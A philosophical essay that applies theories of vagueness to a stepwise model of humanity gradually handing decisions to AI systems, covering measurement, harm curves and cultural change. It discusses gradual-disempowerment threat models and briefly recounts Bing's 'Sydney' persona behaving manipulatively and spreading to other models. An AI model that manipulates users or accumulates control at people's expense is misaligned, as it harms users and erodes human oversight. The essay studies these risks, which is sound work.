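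Łukasiewicz's rules also explain why people find the main premise of the sorites argument so convincing. The premise, "At every step, if people are safe, they are safe at the next," is as true as its least true instance, so it is true to degree 299/300. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both count it as false and have to explain its appeal in some other way.

However, the explanation depends on how the premise is worded. "No safe step comes immediately before one at which people are disempowered" sounds like the same claim, but it is only half true. Near step 550, it is about half true that people are safe and about half true that they are disempowered at the next step, so it is also about half true that a safe step comes immediately before one at which people are disempowered. Machina welcomes this result because he finds the reworded premise much less plausible. Many people would probably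 find the two versions equally convincing, and Łukasiewicz's rules do not explain why.

### Half-true contradictions

At step 550, "people are disempowered and they are not" is half true by these rules, since each part is half true. Machina accepts this, arguing that if Horatio to some extent planted petunias and to some extent did not, it is reasonable to say that to some extent he did both. No contradiction is more than half true, and "either A or not A" is never less than half true, so Machina proposes "a law of the more or less excluded middle". People who say "we are in control and we aren't" may mean something like this.

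The value of "people are disempowered at step 540 but not at step 560" is harder to defend. The sentence seems completely false, because every decision that AI systems make at step 540 is still theirs at step 560. Yet each part of the sentence has a value of 140/300, or about 0.47, and so does the whole. Fine had raised a similar objection, that a blob on the border between pink and red cannot be both. Machina replied that he did not find it obviously false that the blob is both, but it is difficult to say the same about the sentence comparing the two steps.

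The rule for "or" raises a related problem. Someone who hesitates to call a man tall is usually more comfortable saying that he is either tall or of average height. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rule makes this statement no truer than the truer of its two parts.

A different rule for "and" might help. Goguen suggested multiplying the two values, which would make the contradiction at step 550 a quarter true. Łukasiewicz's logic contains a second "and", which Marra (2013), in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*, calls strong conjunction. It adds the two values, subtracts 1, and counts any negative result as 0. This makes every contradiction completely false, along with the sentence about steps 540 and 560. But it also makes "people are disempowered and people are disempowered" completely false at step 550, although that only repeats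 a half-true sentence.

According to Fermüller (2010), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, logicians who study these systems treat several rules as equally good candidates for different uses of "and". The English word "and" may well have more than one meaning. But if people choose the rule for each sentence to get the answer they expect, the rules don't explain that answer.

### Edgington's alternative

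The rules considered so far calculate the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B alone. Edgington's degrees, which she calls verities, also take into account how the two sentences are connected. They measure how close a sentence is to being clearly true. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, illustrates them with two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek. Tim is slightly taller. If we decided to count Tek as definitely tall, we would have to count Tim as tall too, so the verity of "Tim is tall", given that Tek is tall, is 1. The verity of "Tek is tall", given that Tim is tall, is slightly less than 1.

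Edgington's rule for "and" uses these conditional values:

v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B, given A).

If people count as definitely disempowered at step 550, "they are not disempowered" has a verity of 0. The contradiction "they are disempowered and they are not disempowered" therefore has a verity of 0.5 × 0 = 0. Anyone who counts people as disempowered at step 540 must count them as disempowered at step 560, so "they are disempowered at step 540 but not at step 560" also has a verity of 0.

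| Sentence | Value by Łukasiewicz's rules | Value by Edgington's rules |
|---|---|---|
| People are disempowered at step 550 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People are disempowered at step 550 and they are not | 0.5 | 0 |
| People are either disempowered at step 550 or not | 0.5 | 1 |
| People are disempowered at step 540 but not at step 560 | 0.47 | 0 |
| At every step, if people are safe, they are safe at the next | 0.997 | 0 |

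Verities combine as probabilities do, which lets Edgington explain the sorites by comparing it with a puzzle about belief. A careful author can reasonably be confident of every sentence in a long book and still admit in the preface that it must contain a mistake, because many small doubts can add up to a large one.

A sentence's unverity is 1 minus its verity. Edgington shows that in any valid argument, the unverity of the conclusion cannot exceed the total unverity of the premises. "It is not the case that step 500 is safe and step 501 is not" has an unverity of 1/300, and so does the corresponding sentence for every other pair of neighbouring steps from 400 to 700. Three hundred such premises have a total unverity of 1, which is just enough to let a valid argument have a completely false conclusion. Edgington can therefore keep classical logic, whereas Machina has to give up some of its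 laws.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of Edgington's theory. The main premise has a verity of 0, so she cannot say that people believe it because it is almost true. She regards the long argument, with its hundreds of separate premises, as the basic form of the paradox, and thinks people should understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe doubts that people understand it that way. Hardly anybody has considered step 437 on its own. People accept the claim about that step because they think a single handover is too small to matter, and this supports the general premise directly. The book's author, by contrast, does not believe the corresponding general claim, that every sentence in the book is true.

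Keefe seems right about how people think. But the same objection applies to supervaluationism, which Keefe defends, since supervaluationists also count the general premise as false.

It is less clear what verities are degrees of. Edgington denies that they are new truth values and suggests that verities and the ordinary values "true" and "false" describe the same thing without competing. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion. Keefe has asked why the conclusion of the sorites is false if truth is not what decreases along the way. Edgington also does not explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) try to fill this gap with a model that represents concepts as regions of a space. They argue that verities could derive from how concepts relate to one another in that space, and that verities would then plausibly behave like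 probabilities.

A supervaluationist could give similar figures by counting sharpenings, without adding anything new to the theory. "People are disempowered at step 550" is true on 150 of the 301 sharpenings, or about half, and the contradiction is true on none. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, recommends degrees of this kind to people who dislike half-true contradictions.

Edgington's rules are better for reasoning about handover. People often need to compare one step with another, and a logic in which "disempowered at step 540 but not at step 560" is nearly half true will mislead them. Łukasiewicz's rules better explain why the general premise is attractive, but anyone who wants to avoid the paradox has to stop relying on that premise anyway.

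### Whether the numbers are too exact

Critics of both systems ask why "people are disempowered" should be 0.5 true at step 550 and not 0.51. Marra quotes several versions of this objection. Michael Tye complained that degree theories replace vagueness with "the most incredible and refined precision". Keefe asked what could determine that a coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Wright had asked epistemicists what could put the cut-off at one particular step, and degree theorists seem to face a similar question about every borderline step.

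The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply. One straight line is a terrible model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but a polygon with a thousand sides is very good, so repeating a bad idea can improve it. The polygon is a good model even though circles don't have sides, and exact degrees could likewise be useful even if "disempowered" doesn't really have them.

Machina admitted that he could not see how anyone would find the one correct truth value for a sentence. He proposed studying where people start to hesitate over a word and using the results to assign values. These values would be partly arbitrary, like a scientific hypothesis that goes beyond its data. He added that for logical purposes the exact values usually matter less than their order.

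Marra argues that the objection confuses using a logic with assigning particular values to its sentences. The rules of a logic hold whatever values its sentences have, so using them does not commit anyone to a particular figure. Only someone who assigns a sentence a particular value has to explain what fixes that value. The diagnosis of the sorites argument, for example, does not depend on the exact value at each intermediate step. If the truth of "people are disempowered" rises from 0 at step 400 to 1 at step 700, the 300 increases must total 1, however they are distributed. As long as no single step accounts for much of the total, every conditional is nearly true and the long argument still fails.

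*Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith 2008) rules out a big jump with a principle called Closeness. If two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a vague word, then applying the word to one must be very nearly as true as applying it to the other. Suppose again that step 523 is the one at which people let software allocate hospital beds. The worlds before and after this step are very similar, so Closeness implies that the truth of "people are disempowered" changes only slightly. Closeness would allow a big jump if one step handed over a whole nuclear arsenal, because the worlds before and after that step would not be very similar. An epistemicist will reject Closeness, since it assumes that sentences can be almost equally true.

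Smith replies to the charge of false precision by denying that there is one correct assignment of degrees. As Fermüller explains, Smith thinks that the way people use a vague word fits many assignments equally well. One might make "people are disempowered" 0.5 true at step 550, while others might make it 0.4 or 0.6 true. People can safely assert whatever holds on all of them, for example that the sentence is truer at step 600 than at step 500. Smith's view also allows for pairs of sentences that nobody can rank. If Peter is rather nice and rather small, it seems silly to insist that "Peter is nice" must be truer than, less true than or exactly as true as "Peter is small". On Smith's view, their order can differ between acceptable assignments.

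Smith cannot replace degrees with the supervaluationists' sharpenings, because every sharpening has a cut-off, an abrupt change that Closeness forbids. Smith uses degrees to explain why the change is smooth, and the variety of assignments to explain why nothing settles the exact figures. Using both is reasonable, but the question of which assignments are acceptable raises the problem of higher-order vagueness again.

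Smith also holds that a person's confidence in a sentence should equal the degree of truth they expect it to have. Someone who knows that the world is at step 550 should be 50% confident that people are disempowered. Someone who thinks the world is equally likely to be at step 475, where the sentence is 0.25 true, or at step 625, where it is 0.75 true, should also be 50% confident, but this person, unlike the first, could still learn which step the world is at.

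Smith uses the same rules for "and" and "or" as Machina, so the person at step 550 should also be 50% confident in the contradiction, which Williams finds implausible. Smith defines validity in a way that restores classical logic, so "people are either disempowered or not" is a logical truth. But that sentence can be only half true, and Smith then has to recommend only 50% confidence in it. Williams objects that such a logic no longer guides what people should believe.

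### What there is to measure

Even a rough assignment of degrees to "tall" starts from something people can measure, namely height. The share of influence lost played this part in the thousand-step series, but only by assumption. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment is hard to quantify, partly because there is often no outside standard for judging how well a social system serves people. They propose several measures for each of the systems they discuss:

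| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national output, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that people mainly create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how well AI can persuade people or create new ideologies |
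| State | The complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how far ordinary democratic methods still affect what happens |

Some of these are only indirect signs of influence. Kulveit and colleagues include the complexity of legislation because people cannot easily control laws they do not understand, but tax codes were hard to understand long before AI wrote any of them.

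Labour's share of national output is the easiest to find. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If it fell a long way, people would probably lose some of the influence they have because their work is needed.

But a labour share of 60% does not mean that people are 40% disempowered, because much of the rest of national output goes to people who own companies and property. A fall in labour's share might mean only that some people had gained influence over others. We also couldn't tell from the fall alone what had caused it or who was making the decisions. A firm could pay its workers less while managers still decide everything, or pay them generously while software runs the business. Employees could even earn more while their share fell, if the economy grew faster than their pay.

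Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) look for something more basic to measure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. People could similarly keep command of every AI system but lack control because they could not reliably get what they want. They could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupted the things they rely on.

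According to Chin and colleagues, a person or group is in control only if it can set and change its goals, observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system it relies on must not work against one another.

Chin and colleagues conclude that control can be partial, and that it varies by level and by who holds it. Suppose a hospital lets software allocate its beds. The ward managers lose control over who gets which bed, but the hospital's board may keep control over how well the hospital treats its patients, as long as it can see the results and change the software's instructions. The amount of control lost then differs between the managers and the board, and may differ again for the patients, who perhaps never had much.

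A single scale for all of humanity is even harder to define, because a group can set goals only if it has some way of agreeing on them. Some writers argue that humanity never had control of its future. If so, a scale that starts from full control at step 0 describes a situation that never existed.

### Combining three losses

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and measured people's loss of influence as 0.8 in the economy, 0.5 in culture and 0.3 in the state, they would still have to choose how to combine the three figures. The overall degree of disempowerment would be 0.53 if they took the average, 0.3 if they took the lowest figure and 0.8 if they took the highest.

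Each method fits a different idea of disempowerment. Taking the lowest figure makes sense if people are disempowered only when they have lost influence over every system, so voters who still control the state are not disempowered. Taking the highest makes sense if losing influence over one major system is enough. Taking the average makes sense if influence over one system can make up for losing it over another, and if all three systems matter equally.

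On the scale used for the thousand steps, "people are disempowered" starts to become true at a loss of 0.4 and is completely true at 0.7. The table applies that scale to these losses and to a second possible world in which people have lost 0.6 of their influence in each system.

| Method | Truth of "people are disempowered" if the losses are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 | Truth if all three losses are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
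| Lowest loss | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average loss | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Highest loss | 1 | 0.67 |

In the first world the sentence is completely false, completely true or somewhere in between, depending on the method. The order of the two worlds also depends on the method. People are more disempowered in the second world if one uses the lowest loss or the average, and in the first if one uses the highest. Machina's reply to doubts about exact values, that the order is what usually matters, is therefore not enough.

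The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with colours. Two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation in ways that leave neither clearly redder. Machina thought that difficulties in comparing sentences were really difficulties in assigning their values. His rule for words with several conflicting sets of criteria was that a sentence's value should lie somewhere between the values the different criteria give it. In the first world, this allows any value from 0 to 1. If Smith counted all three methods as acceptable, the result would be much the same.

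Losses in different systems reinforce one another, so a loss of 0.8 in the economy may mean that the other two figures will soon rise. That prediction is one reason to distrust the average, but it does not determine how much influence people have now.

Speakers can avoid some of the disagreement by saying whether they mean influence over the economy, the state or everything at once. Governments could avoid choosing a method by publishing the three losses separately, but each loss would still combine several measures. Calculating the economic loss alone would require weighing labour's share of output against the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes, and the two might move in opposite directions.

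## Whether harm jumps at the line or only accumulates

Suppose epistemicists are right, and people become disempowered at step 523, when software takes over the allocation of hospital beds. Of the thousand handovers, only that one would make "people are disempowered" true. It does not follow that it does more damage than the others, and there is a fairly simple argument that it does not, which does not depend on which theory of vagueness is correct.

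### Harm that follows the amount

1. How badly off people are at a given step depends on how much influence they have lost by then.
2. A single handover changes that amount very little.
3. A very small change in the amount makes only a very small difference to how badly off people are.
4. Therefore, the handover that takes people across the cut-off makes them only very slightly worse off.

Each handover of control to AI may do a little harm, and a thousand small harms can add up to an enormous one. This argument therefore doesn't lead to an absurd conclusion, as the sorites argument does.

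The first premise is a moral claim. The argument would still work for someone who cares more about people's safety or wages than about their influence, as long as safety or wages also changed only slightly at each step. The second premise is true of the thousand-step series because the model divides important decisions into small ones. The third is the easiest to dispute because it rules out any sudden jump in harm.

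Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, defends a similar principle, that justice forbids treating very similar people very differently. He applies it to the doctrine that everyone goes either to Heaven or to a far worse Hell, by a criterion that a just God controls. Any plausible criterion, such as charity or sincere faith, comes in degrees or has borderline cases, so one person could go to Heaven and another, almost identical, to Hell. Sider thinks this would be unjust. A college with limited places has an excuse for turning away an applicant who just missed the standard, but Heaven presumably has room for everyone.

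An epistemicist could reply that there is an exact line between the faithful and the faithless, and that God knows where it is. Sider answers that such a line would matter to the meaning of "faithful" but wouldn't matter much morally. Similarly, a man who becomes bald by losing one hair has no more reason to regret losing that hair than the one he lost the day before.

"Lamentable" is vague too, so epistemicists must accept that there is a first lamentable state of hair loss. Sider grants this but points out that this state need not be much more lamentable than the one before it. Similarly, the first step at which people's loss of influence is catastrophic could be only slightly worse than the previous step. "Catastrophic" suggests a large difference because people mostly use it to contrast cases that are far apart. The early eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, whom Dougherty quotes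 in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, compared right and wrong to white and black. The two colours are very different, but one can shade into the other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find the boundary.

The same holds for Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe. If the threshold is half of the future's expected value, a loss of 50.1% qualifies and a loss of 49.9% does not, although the two are almost equally bad.

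### Where harm could jump

The argument fails if one handover has much larger effects than the ones just before and after it. Suppose the last engineers who can restart the power grid by hand lose their jobs at step 600. If people could have regained control only with those engineers' help, that handover does far more harm than the one before it, even if nobody notices a difference that day. Greaves points out that most of the value lost in an existential catastrophe is spread across the whole future, so looking only at the event would miss most of the damage.

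Any handover might also do enormous harm by accident. Greaves imagines that helping somebody across the road changes who is born later and so leads, a century on, to a permanent dictatorship. Such an accident could follow step 12 as easily as step 523, so it gives people no particular reason to fear the cut-off.

Harm could also jump if people lose a right or a status all at once. A legislature may lose the legal power to dismiss an AI system from one day to the next, though the loss does little harm if the legislature could never have used that power in practice.

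A status that depends on something gradual is harder to assess. Dougherty gives the example of a human embryo growing in an artificial incubator. At some stage most people would give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that it gains this status in a single millisecond, when a strand of protein binds. Self-government might be a status of this kind. Someone could hold that a people either governs itself or does not, and that ceasing to do so is a great loss, however small the change that causes it. That person would reject the third premise, but would have to accept that handing over hospital beds could be the step that ends humanity's self-government.

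A moral duty can also begin at a threshold. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) gives the example of a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park, who may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Similarly, governments might have a duty to switch off AI systems once people have lost meaningful influence, even if that required great sacrifices. People would be hardly any worse off at that threshold than one step earlier, so the harm could still rise smoothly even though what governments owe them would jump.

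It may not matter much if a government only just breaches such a duty. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, asks how many milliseconds of pleasure would compensate someone for a broken toe. If there is an exact minimum, an act that provides it may be permissible while an otherwise identical act that falls one millisecond short is wrong. Dougherty concludes that people who believe in such cut-offs may have to treat the difference between permissible and wrong as less important. A government that acted one step too late would have acted wrongly, but it would have done only slightly more harm than one that acted just in time.

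Some moral theories have no thresholds of this kind. Schoenfield mentions theories that only rank acts as better or worse, without classing any as "permissible" or "required". On such a theory, governments might have a stronger reason to stop at each successive step, but stopping would never become a duty.

### Three curves

The table compares three ways harm could build up over the thousand handovers, each totaling 1,000 units. On the smooth curve, every handover does one unit of harm. On the kinked curve, each of the first 500 does half a unit and each of the rest does one and a half. On the stepped curve, every handover does half a unit except the one at step 600, which does 500.5.

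| Step | Total harm, smooth curve | Total harm, kinked curve | Total harm, stepped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 599 | 599 | 398.5 | 299.5 |
| 600 | 600 | 400 | 800 |
| 700 | 700 | 550 | 850 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the harm follows the smooth curve, the three theories of vagueness agree on how much harm people would suffer. The total at step 550, for example, is 550 units on all three. Epistemicists put a hidden line at one step and supervaluationists allow 301 possible lines, but whichever handover crosses the line does one unit of harm, like every other handover. Degree theorists can say that "people are disempowered" becomes gradually truer between steps 400 and 700, but this doesn't change the harm done at each step.

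The kinked curve has no jump in the total, but each handover after step 500 does three times as much harm as before. This might happen if people lost a backup that had let them correct the systems' mistakes easily. Researchers could look for such a cause without a theory of vagueness. But if the bend comes when people "can no longer correct serious mistakes", its position is vague too. Epistemicists would say the bend has an exact but unknown position, and supervaluationists would say it has a range of acceptable ones. A degree theorist could replace the sharp bend with a gradual one, in which the harm per handover rises as the phrase becomes truer. These differences matter little, since moving the bend by twenty steps changes the total harm at any later step by only twenty units.

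On the stepped curve, it matters a great deal whether people stop at step 599 or step 600. But the cut-off of "disempowered" might still be at step 523, where the handover does only half a unit of harm. Defenders of each of the three theories could instead make the word fit the jump. Epistemicists could say that "disempowered" refers to whatever lies beyond the jump, as "water" refers to H₂O. Supervaluationists could say that step 600 is the only acceptable cut-off. Degree theorists could say that there is a big jump in truth at step 600, which Smith's principle of Closeness would permit. In each case the line would matter because of the harm, and people could find it by investigating what causes the harm.

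### If "catastrophe" names a moral kind

Some people will object that "catastrophe" is a moral word, unlike "heap" or "bald", and that its boundary must therefore matter morally. The strongest version of this view is what Dougherty calls robust realism, according to which moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world, whatever people think or say about them. A robust realist could hold that existential catastrophes form a kind, much as orangutans do.

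Dougherty explains how this could help an epistemicist. If there is a natural kind close to what people call "orangutans", the word may refer to exactly that kind, even though nobody knows precisely which of the animals' distant ancestors belong to it. Philosophers call such a kind a "reference magnet". A moral kind could similarly give "catastrophe" an exact boundary that usage alone could not. This would answer Wright's question about how usage could select one step out of a thousand, though only for words that name such kinds.

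The drawback is that some moral facts would be unknowable. If someone has promised to be at a restaurant at seven, there would be an exact limit, to the cent, on how much they must be willing to spend on a taxi, and no amount of reflection would reveal it. Some philosophers deny that such facts exist because they think a moral fact must be able to guide action. A duty to stop the handovers at step 522 could not guide a government that had no way of identifying that step.

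If supervaluationists are right about moral words, by contrast, "catastrophe" has many possible boundaries, and none has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow". He doubts that this account is complete. Someone looking at a reddish-orange patch can stop wondering whether it is red once they accept that English does not settle the matter, but someone deciding whether to end a pregnancy at nineteen weeks would still be troubled after learning that the conventions for "permissible" leave the case open. Similarly, officials at step 550 might accept that it is unsettled whether "catastrophe" applies there and still not know whether to approve the next handover.

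This shows that the officials want more than a fact about language, but it is weaker evidence that they need a sharper or deeper meaning of "catastrophe". Without using the word, they could ask how much influence people have lost, how much more those people would lose in the next handover and what they would get in return.

Schoenfield argues that robust realists should locate moral vagueness in the world. She describes a couple who agonise over whether they may end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they are relieved to discover that the word applies to their case. Schoenfield thinks this is absurd, because surveys of usage cannot resolve a moral dilemma.

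But if slight changes in usage alter what "permissible" refers to, such data could in principle settle the question. This is a problem for the usual forms of supervaluationism and also for Williamson, who explains people's ignorance of cut-offs by how easily meanings shift. (Sorensen's explanation, that some truths have nothing that makes them true, has a different problem. It was meant for truths that could have been otherwise, and moral truths plausibly could not have been.)

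Suppose instead that slight changes in usage make no difference because the word is anchored to a moral property. If it is anchored to one exact property, its meaning is settled. If several properties are equally good candidates, usage could still narrow them down, and the anthropologist example applies again. If usage could never narrow them down, Schoenfield argues, the vagueness would remain even for speakers who knew everything and had a perfect language, so its source is the world.

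If Schoenfield is right and "catastrophe" names a moral kind, nobody could say at step 550 whether a catastrophe had begun, not even an AI system that knew every fact about power and every use of the word. She does not answer the well-known objections to vagueness in the world, and she accepts that some readers will prefer to give up robust realism or moral vagueness.

Realists face a further difficulty if moral properties are vague. Constantinescu, as discussed by Asgeirsson in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, argues that a vague moral property could arise from an open-ended variety of natural facts with nothing obvious in common. It is then hard to see why it counts as a single real property, unless it can be identified with something that has effects in the natural world. "Existential catastrophe" looks vulnerable to this objection because it covers extinction,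 a collapse without recovery and a permanent dictatorship. Asgeirsson replies that the difficulty comes from the property's many dimensions, not from its vagueness. That seems right for disempowerment, since it would still be hard to combine losses in the economy, culture and the state even if each loss had an exact value.

### Replies that keep the vagueness in language or ignorance

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that a realist can still treat moral vagueness as a matter of language. On his account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to blame people who do what we call wrong. That reference does not depend on which acts a community calls wrong, so the anthropologist's surveys would not help the couple. But several exact properties might justify blame equally well, and then nothing would settle which of them "wrong" refers to.

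Schoenfield replies in advance that the vagueness would then survive in a perfect language, and so would belong to the world. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but nobody has said which is which. There may therefore be no settled answer to whether a given particle is an elecuark, even though the particle itself need not be vague. This convincingly answers the argument that vague words for basic properties must reflect a vague world.

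Sud acknowledges that this view requires a great many exact moral properties, each with a slightly different cutoff. For the handovers, we could suppose that "catastrophe" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to respond with emergency measures. A property that begins at step 523 and one that begins at step 524 would probably fit that description equally well. A realist who accepts this can still say that catastrophes are real, but has no reason to think that either step is special.

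Others defend the views Schoenfield rejects. On Wen's account, the meanings of moral words shift with usage, which Wen argues is compatible with a minimal form of moral realism. Hawthorne argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) that the recent objections to treating moral vagueness as ignorance fail. Domosławski also extends Williamson's approach to moral words.

An epistemicist could say that the couple would learn from the anthropologist's data whether the word "permissible" applies, but would gain no new reason for or against ending the pregnancy. The couple's night's work seems beside the point because they wanted such a reason. This reply is plausible, but it makes the cut-off less important, since learning where it is would give people no new reason to act.

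### When the choice of theory changes the harm

If all the harm comes from being disempowered, and none from merely losing influence, the shape of the curve depends on the theory of vagueness. The table again uses a total of 1,000 units of harm and puts the epistemicist's cut-off at step 523. For the degree theory, it sets the harm in proportion to how true "people are disempowered" is.

| Step | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theory |
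|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 522 | 0 | Unsettled whether 0 or 1,000 | 407 |
| 523 | 1,000 | Unsettled whether 0 or 1,000 | 410 |
| 700 | 1,000 | Unsettled whether 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 701 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Handing over hospital beds at step 523 now does all the harm if epistemicism is true, and about 3 units of harm if the degree theory is true. If supervaluationism is true, there is no settled answer about whether it does all the harm or none. The theories therefore differ on how bad a particular decision is, not only on how to describe it.

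Few people would accept the table's assumption, which implies that the first 400 handovers do no harm, although by then people have lost two-fifths of their influence, and that nothing after step 701 makes matters worse. A more moderate view is that nine-tenths of the harm is proportional to the influence lost, and a tenth comes from ceasing to be a self-governing people. If both parts build up evenly, a degree theorist would assign 0.9 units of harm to most handovers and about 1.2 to those in the borderline region. If self-government ends at an exact step, the handover at that step does 100.9 units of harm, 112 times as much as the one before it.

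An epistemicist who gives self-government this kind of weight has to explain why handing over hospital beds is 112 times as bad as the previous handover, when the two change people's lives about equally. An epistemicist who follows Sider can keep the exact cut-off and deny that crossing it does extra harm.

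## When the people judging change along the way

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists all discuss vague words as if an observer were judging a finished series from outside, by one fixed standard. That works for heaps, because adding grains of sand does not change the observer. But people who hand decisions to AI systems would be judging a process while living through it. By step 600 they might rely on those systems for news, advice and company, and many would be too young to remember step 100.

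### How a handover could change its judges

Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. People in the modern West treat individual freedom as central to a good life, which many past societies would have found wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems wrote most of the stories, selected the news and gave much of the advice, they would influence the values people use to judge whether they have lost anything.

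A person who has never met a human judge may not expect one. People may also notice less, because few will be able to spot a mistake if software runs a ministry, writes the report on the ministry's performance and summarises that report for voters. Dependence on AI may also come to seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Hardly anyone thinks of hiring a lawyer as a loss of influence.

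Kulveit and colleagues say that societies learn to handle new technologies by developing cultural "antibodies", a shared awareness of the risks and how to avoid them. But this took decades for spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and AI may produce subtler versions of all three while speeding up cultural change.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further and calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". Sahoo argues that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but that a change in what they want need not feel like a loss. Sahoo gives no data for this. The paper also defines memetic capture as the displacement of people from the making of their own culture, but only if they can no longer recognise that displacement. This definition cannot show that people would fail to notice being displaced, because it excludes any case in which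 they do notice.

The obvious objection is that people have absorbed disruptive technologies before without losing their judgment. Printing changed what people read and believed, but they still criticised what they read. The examples of antibodies partly support this objection, since people did learn to distrust spam. So does the case of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, although both Sahoo and Kulveit and colleagues present it as a warning. In early 2023 the chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and some models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. A piece of culture had begun to spread from machine to machine. But people noticed it almost immediately, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

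Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies changed how people made and shared culture but still needed people to do it. A printing press cannot write or discuss a book, whereas AI could eventually do both. This difference makes the history of printing a poor guide, but it does not show that people's judgment will fail. AI could even improve their judgment, for instance by giving anyone who asked a list of every power their town council had lost since 2020.

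### Standards that depend on the speaker

Contextualists hold that what a vague word applies to depends partly on the speaker's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their view of the sorites argument to a walk towards the horizon, which nobody can reach because it moves as they walk.

*Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000; she later published as Delia Graff Fara) describes a casting agent who needs somebody to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair. She tells an actor with a little hair that he is not bald. The next day she is casting Mikhail Gorbachev, who had some hair, and tells the same actor that he is bald. Both remarks can be true, because she has changed her standard for baldness.

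Graff adds the rule that if two things are very similar and the speaker is attending to the similarity, a vague word must apply to both or to neither. The boundary can fall between them when nobody is comparing them, but it "can never be where we are looking". Suppose an art collector keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another, and receives a canvas that shades smoothly from red to orange. If she cuts it in two without thinking and puts one half in each room, she can probably say truthfully afterwards that one room contains only red and the other only orange. If she searches for the right place to cut, she will not find it, because the colours on either side of any cut look too alike.

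So whenever a manager compares step 522 with step 523, it is true that the handover makes no difference between those two steps, because the comparison moves the boundary elsewhere. The general premise of the sorites argument is still false, but people believe it because every instance they check is true when they check it. Both epistemicists and supervaluationists can accept this explanation. Graff holds that every sentence is true or false, but shows that a supervaluationist could adopt the rule by excluding any sharpening that separates the two things the speaker is comparing.

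Graff argues that standards change with people's interests. On her account, a tall person has significantly more height than some norm, and which differences are significant depends on what the speaker cares about. The norm may be what is typical or what the speaker expected. An aunt who has not seen her nephew for months can exclaim that he is so tall, even if he is short for his age, because he is taller than she expected. "Disempowered" might similarly mean having significantly less influence than some norm. If the norm is what people expected, those who always expected software to run the courts will not feel that the word fits once software runs them.

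But norms do not automatically change when the facts do. Graff says that if an accident killed all the tall basketball players, the tallest survivor would not become tall for a basketball player, and fans could lament that no tall players were left. Likewise, people at step 600 could keep judging their parliament by what parliaments used to do.

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro gives speakers more freedom. On his view, a competent speaker who calls a borderline case "bald" makes the description correct, provided the audience does not resist. At step 550, a government could then make it true that people still have meaningful influence by saying so, as long as nobody objected. This discretion is harmless in a conversation about someone's hair, but more worrying if the audience gets its opinions from the systems whose power is in question. It does not extend to clear cases, so a government that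 said the same at step 900 would be wrong.

Critics doubt that contextualism solves the sorites paradox. Jason Stanley constructs a version in which the vague word occurs only once: "If people are safe at step 500, then they are at step 501 too, and if they are at step 501, then they are at step 502 too," and so on. The standard for "safe" cannot change partway through, yet the argument is as tempting as before. Roy Sorensen objects that some sorites arguments are too complicated for anyone to think through, so nothing that happens in people's minds can explain what is wrong with those arguments. Both objections seem strong, but people's standards could still change during a handover even if that does not explain the paradox.

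### A verdict at every step

Suppose a panel of citizens has to answer the question "Are people disempowered?" with "yes" or "no" at each of the thousand steps. Philosophers call this a forced march. The panel will say "no" at step 0 and "yes" at step 1,000, so its answer must change between two neighbouring steps, even if no theory can justify the change there. The switch doesn't show that "disempowered" has a cut-off at that point, since another panel might switch 80 steps later, and so might the same panel on another day.

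Diana Raffman has proposed an account of how people can switch verdicts along a series without drawing a line. Between one verdict and the next, their way of seeing the series changes suddenly, as when a drawing of a duck starts to look like a rabbit. They then keep to the new verdict for as long as they can, so if somebody leads them back along the series, they apply it to some cases they had classified the other way. Psychologists call this hysteresis. A panel that first answered "yes" at step 600 might therefore say, if asked again about step 590, that people were already disempowered then, although it had earlier answered "no".

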